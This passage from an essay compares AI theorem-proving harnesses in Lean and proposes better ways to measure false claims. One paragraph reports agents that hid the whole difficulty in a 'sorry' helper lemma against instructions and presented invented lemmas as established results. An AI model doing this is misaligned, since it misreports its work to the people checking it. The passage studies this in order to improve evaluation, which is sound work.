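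A more useful comparison would have been with GPT-5.5 in an ordinary coding agent, given the same budget and allowed to edit anything. It might have done fairly well, since the mathematician Boris Alexeev had already formalized one of the seven targets using Codex, a general-purpose coding agent.

LeanMarathon's two versions are better matched for comparison, since both worked on the same paper, but their results don't support tightening every limit. The successful version let the Refiner read more than before but made it harder for Workers to stop.

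### The same model with less coordination

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, comes in several versions that share a model and a proof checker. In the full version, teams of provers based on Gemini 3.1 Pro draw on a shared pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The provers can also pass single steps to AlphaProof, a program trained to prove theorems in Lean. In the basic version, each prover works alone. It writes a proof in Lean, reads the errors, tries again, and leaves notes for its next round.

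The full version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each. Chaudhuri and colleagues then tried the basic version on those nine, and it solved them all. The basic version cost two to five times as much as the full version on two harder problems, numbers 125 and 138, but about half as much on the others.

The researchers chose the nine problems because the full version had solved them. They did not run the basic version on the other 344, where it might have found solutions that the full version missed. The cost per success also leaves out the money spent on the 344 failures, which anyone planning a similar search would have to pay.

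Both versions constrain the agents. They can edit only marked parts of the file, a validator rejects unsafe changes to the target, and no proof counts until Lean accepts it. The basic version lacks the ranking, the shared pool and AlphaProof. So the result is evidence that a team needs less coordination once it has a strict check and a locked statement, but it doesn't show how teams with neither would do.

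Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *h1*, testing their harness against the published Nexus results on five open Erdős problems, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In h1, one agent edits a Lean file, sees the errors after every edit, and sends each submission to an outside validator. After a rejection, a model summarises what the agent has learned, and the agent continues until the validator accepts a proof or the money runs out.

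| System | Success rate | Mean cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic Nexus, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full Nexus | 76% | $317 |

Including the cost of failed searches raises h1's figure to $138. The table omits a sixth problem, number 125, on which all 16 of h1's attempts ended in Lean timeouts. The full version of Nexus therefore keeps its advantage on that problem, where coordination had helped before. The tools were also unequal, since h1 can search Mathlib and the basic version of Nexus has no dedicated search.

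Across 707 benchmark problems, Moalla and colleagues found only two that a more elaborate system solved and h1 could not, though h1 sometimes needed repeated attempts or a newer model. They recommend trying a strong model in a simple loop before designing a workflow for it. That seems right for single theorems, but h1 works on one file, and they acknowledge that a project like Fermat's Last Theorem needs parallel agents and a record of dependencies across files. LeanMarathon's scopes are meant to stop agents from spoiling one another's work, and a test with one agent can't measure that benefit.

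### An available check and a forced one

The h1 experiments also provide the most useful measurement of a forced check's effect. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding agent Claude Code, solved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems in Lean. It solved 73 when given h1's prompt and Lean tools, and 83 when run in h1 itself.

In the 73-point version, the model could call the validator, but it could also stop without doing so or give up after a rejection. In h1 the harness makes that decision. The last ten points can't all be attributed to the forced check, because h1 also adds the summaries between attempts. A check that prevents an agent from stopping also makes it use more computing, so part of the constraint's benefit comes from the extra computing. I don't think any experiment of this kind can avoid that problem entirely.

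In another experiment, Moalla and colleagues gave the extra computing to the agent with less guidance. On six Erdős problems, they compared one attempt using detailed instructions with six attempts using one-line prompts, with a limit of $150 on each attempt. The detailed instructions set rules for keeping the statement intact and told the agent not to give up merely because a problem was open. The single attempt did better, so good instructions can help more than a sixfold budget, at least for this model.

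Checking a proof takes little time compared with writing one. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which an open-weight model writes Lean proofs and revises them using the checker's feedback. The service proved 670 of 672 undergraduate competition problems. Lean checking took 9% of the run time and the model's output took 86%, so most of the extra computing from a forced check comes from the further attempts it leads to.

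### Why solved problems are a poor measure

All these comparisons count solved problems, so an agent scores zero on a problem whether it admits a gap or announces a false proof. Suppose two teams each attempt 100 problems and solve 20. One reports 20 proofs and 80 failures, while the other reports 70 proofs, 50 of which are wrong. Both score 20%, but a proof picked at random from the second team has only a 29% chance of being correct, and an expert has to read 70 proofs instead of 20.

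When Aristotle failed, its unfinished files marked the gaps with `sorry` and its reports named the missing results. A supervisor would want exactly this from a stuck agent, but the comparison records only the failure. STAR-PólyaMath's score likewise doesn't separate wrong answers from runs that the supervisor aborted.

In benchmarks that use Lean, the checker also discards false claims before anyone counts them. Chaudhuri and colleagues examined a sample of failed Nexus runs and found that the agents frequently moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. They did this despite explicit instructions not to. In several other runs, the best attempts relied on lemmas that the agents had invented but described as established results. Lean kept these attempts from counting as proofs, but the agents still made them, and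 the researchers give no figures for how often.

Drift can raise the number of apparent solutions. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 formal statements listed as open problems, and it settled eight. It also found short disproofs of several incorrectly formalized statements. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a hypothesis missing. Grigori Perelman proved the actual conjecture more than twenty years ago, but someone counting carelessly would have counted the disproof of the flawed version as a success.

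A fixed budget, like the $300 per problem in FrontierMath Erdős, makes it harder to raise a score by spending more on computing. But as Burnham explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the systems have to prove or disprove statements formalized in Lean, so the benchmark doesn't count how often they falsely announce a result.

### What a direct test would count

A direct test would run several versions of one harness with the same model and budget, changing one constraint at a time. Some of the statements the agent is asked to prove should be false, and some of the supplied lemmas should contain known errors. Experts would assess the reports without knowing which version produced each one.

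The first is the number of false claims per run, which should be reported with the total number of claims. On the ten problems in First Proof's October round, Siege submitted five answers and got two wrong, while GPT-6 Astra submitted ten and got three wrong. Siege had fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of its answers was wrong. Wrong answers only approximate false claims, because a failed answer that openly admits its gap isn't a false claim.

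Statements that change without notice are harder to count. BrokenArXiv scores such changes separately, but only in single responses. Agents noticed 32 faults in LeanMarathon's largest run, and the Refiner attributed 26 of them to drift from the source. The number of faults the agents missed is unknown. Two separate audits could give an estimate. If one auditor finds 20 changed statements, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the first auditor found two thirds of the second's list. If the first auditor also found two thirds of all the changed statements, there are about 30, of which 25 are known. The estimate would be too low if both auditors tended to miss the same changes.

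The published figures mostly show how often each gate acted rather than how many errors it caught. Wu and colleagues report that 36% of STAR-PólyaMath's Apex runs returned to an earlier step at least once and 18% adopted a new plan, but nobody checked whether each decision was right. In LeanMarathon's Erdős–Graham run, 44 of 58 Workers produced changes that passed and merged, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the other 14 had made a mathematical mistake. Such figures would be much more informative if researchers planted errors, because they would know what there was to catch.

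The last measure is how much correct work a gate wrongly blocks. Kong and colleagues measured this for reviewer models on finished proofs, and a similar count is possible during a run. In the failed version of LeanMarathon, 14 of the 137 issues cited a limit on proof length, which is no reason to think a lemma is wrong. None of the 16 issues in the successful version did. These counts are at best a minimum for wrongful objections, since an objection can sound mathematical and still be mistaken.

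A test like this would need many more runs than the studies above used. If a constraint halved the share of runs that end in a false claim, from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At $300 a run, the 400 runs would cost $120,000, plus the experts' fees for reading the results.
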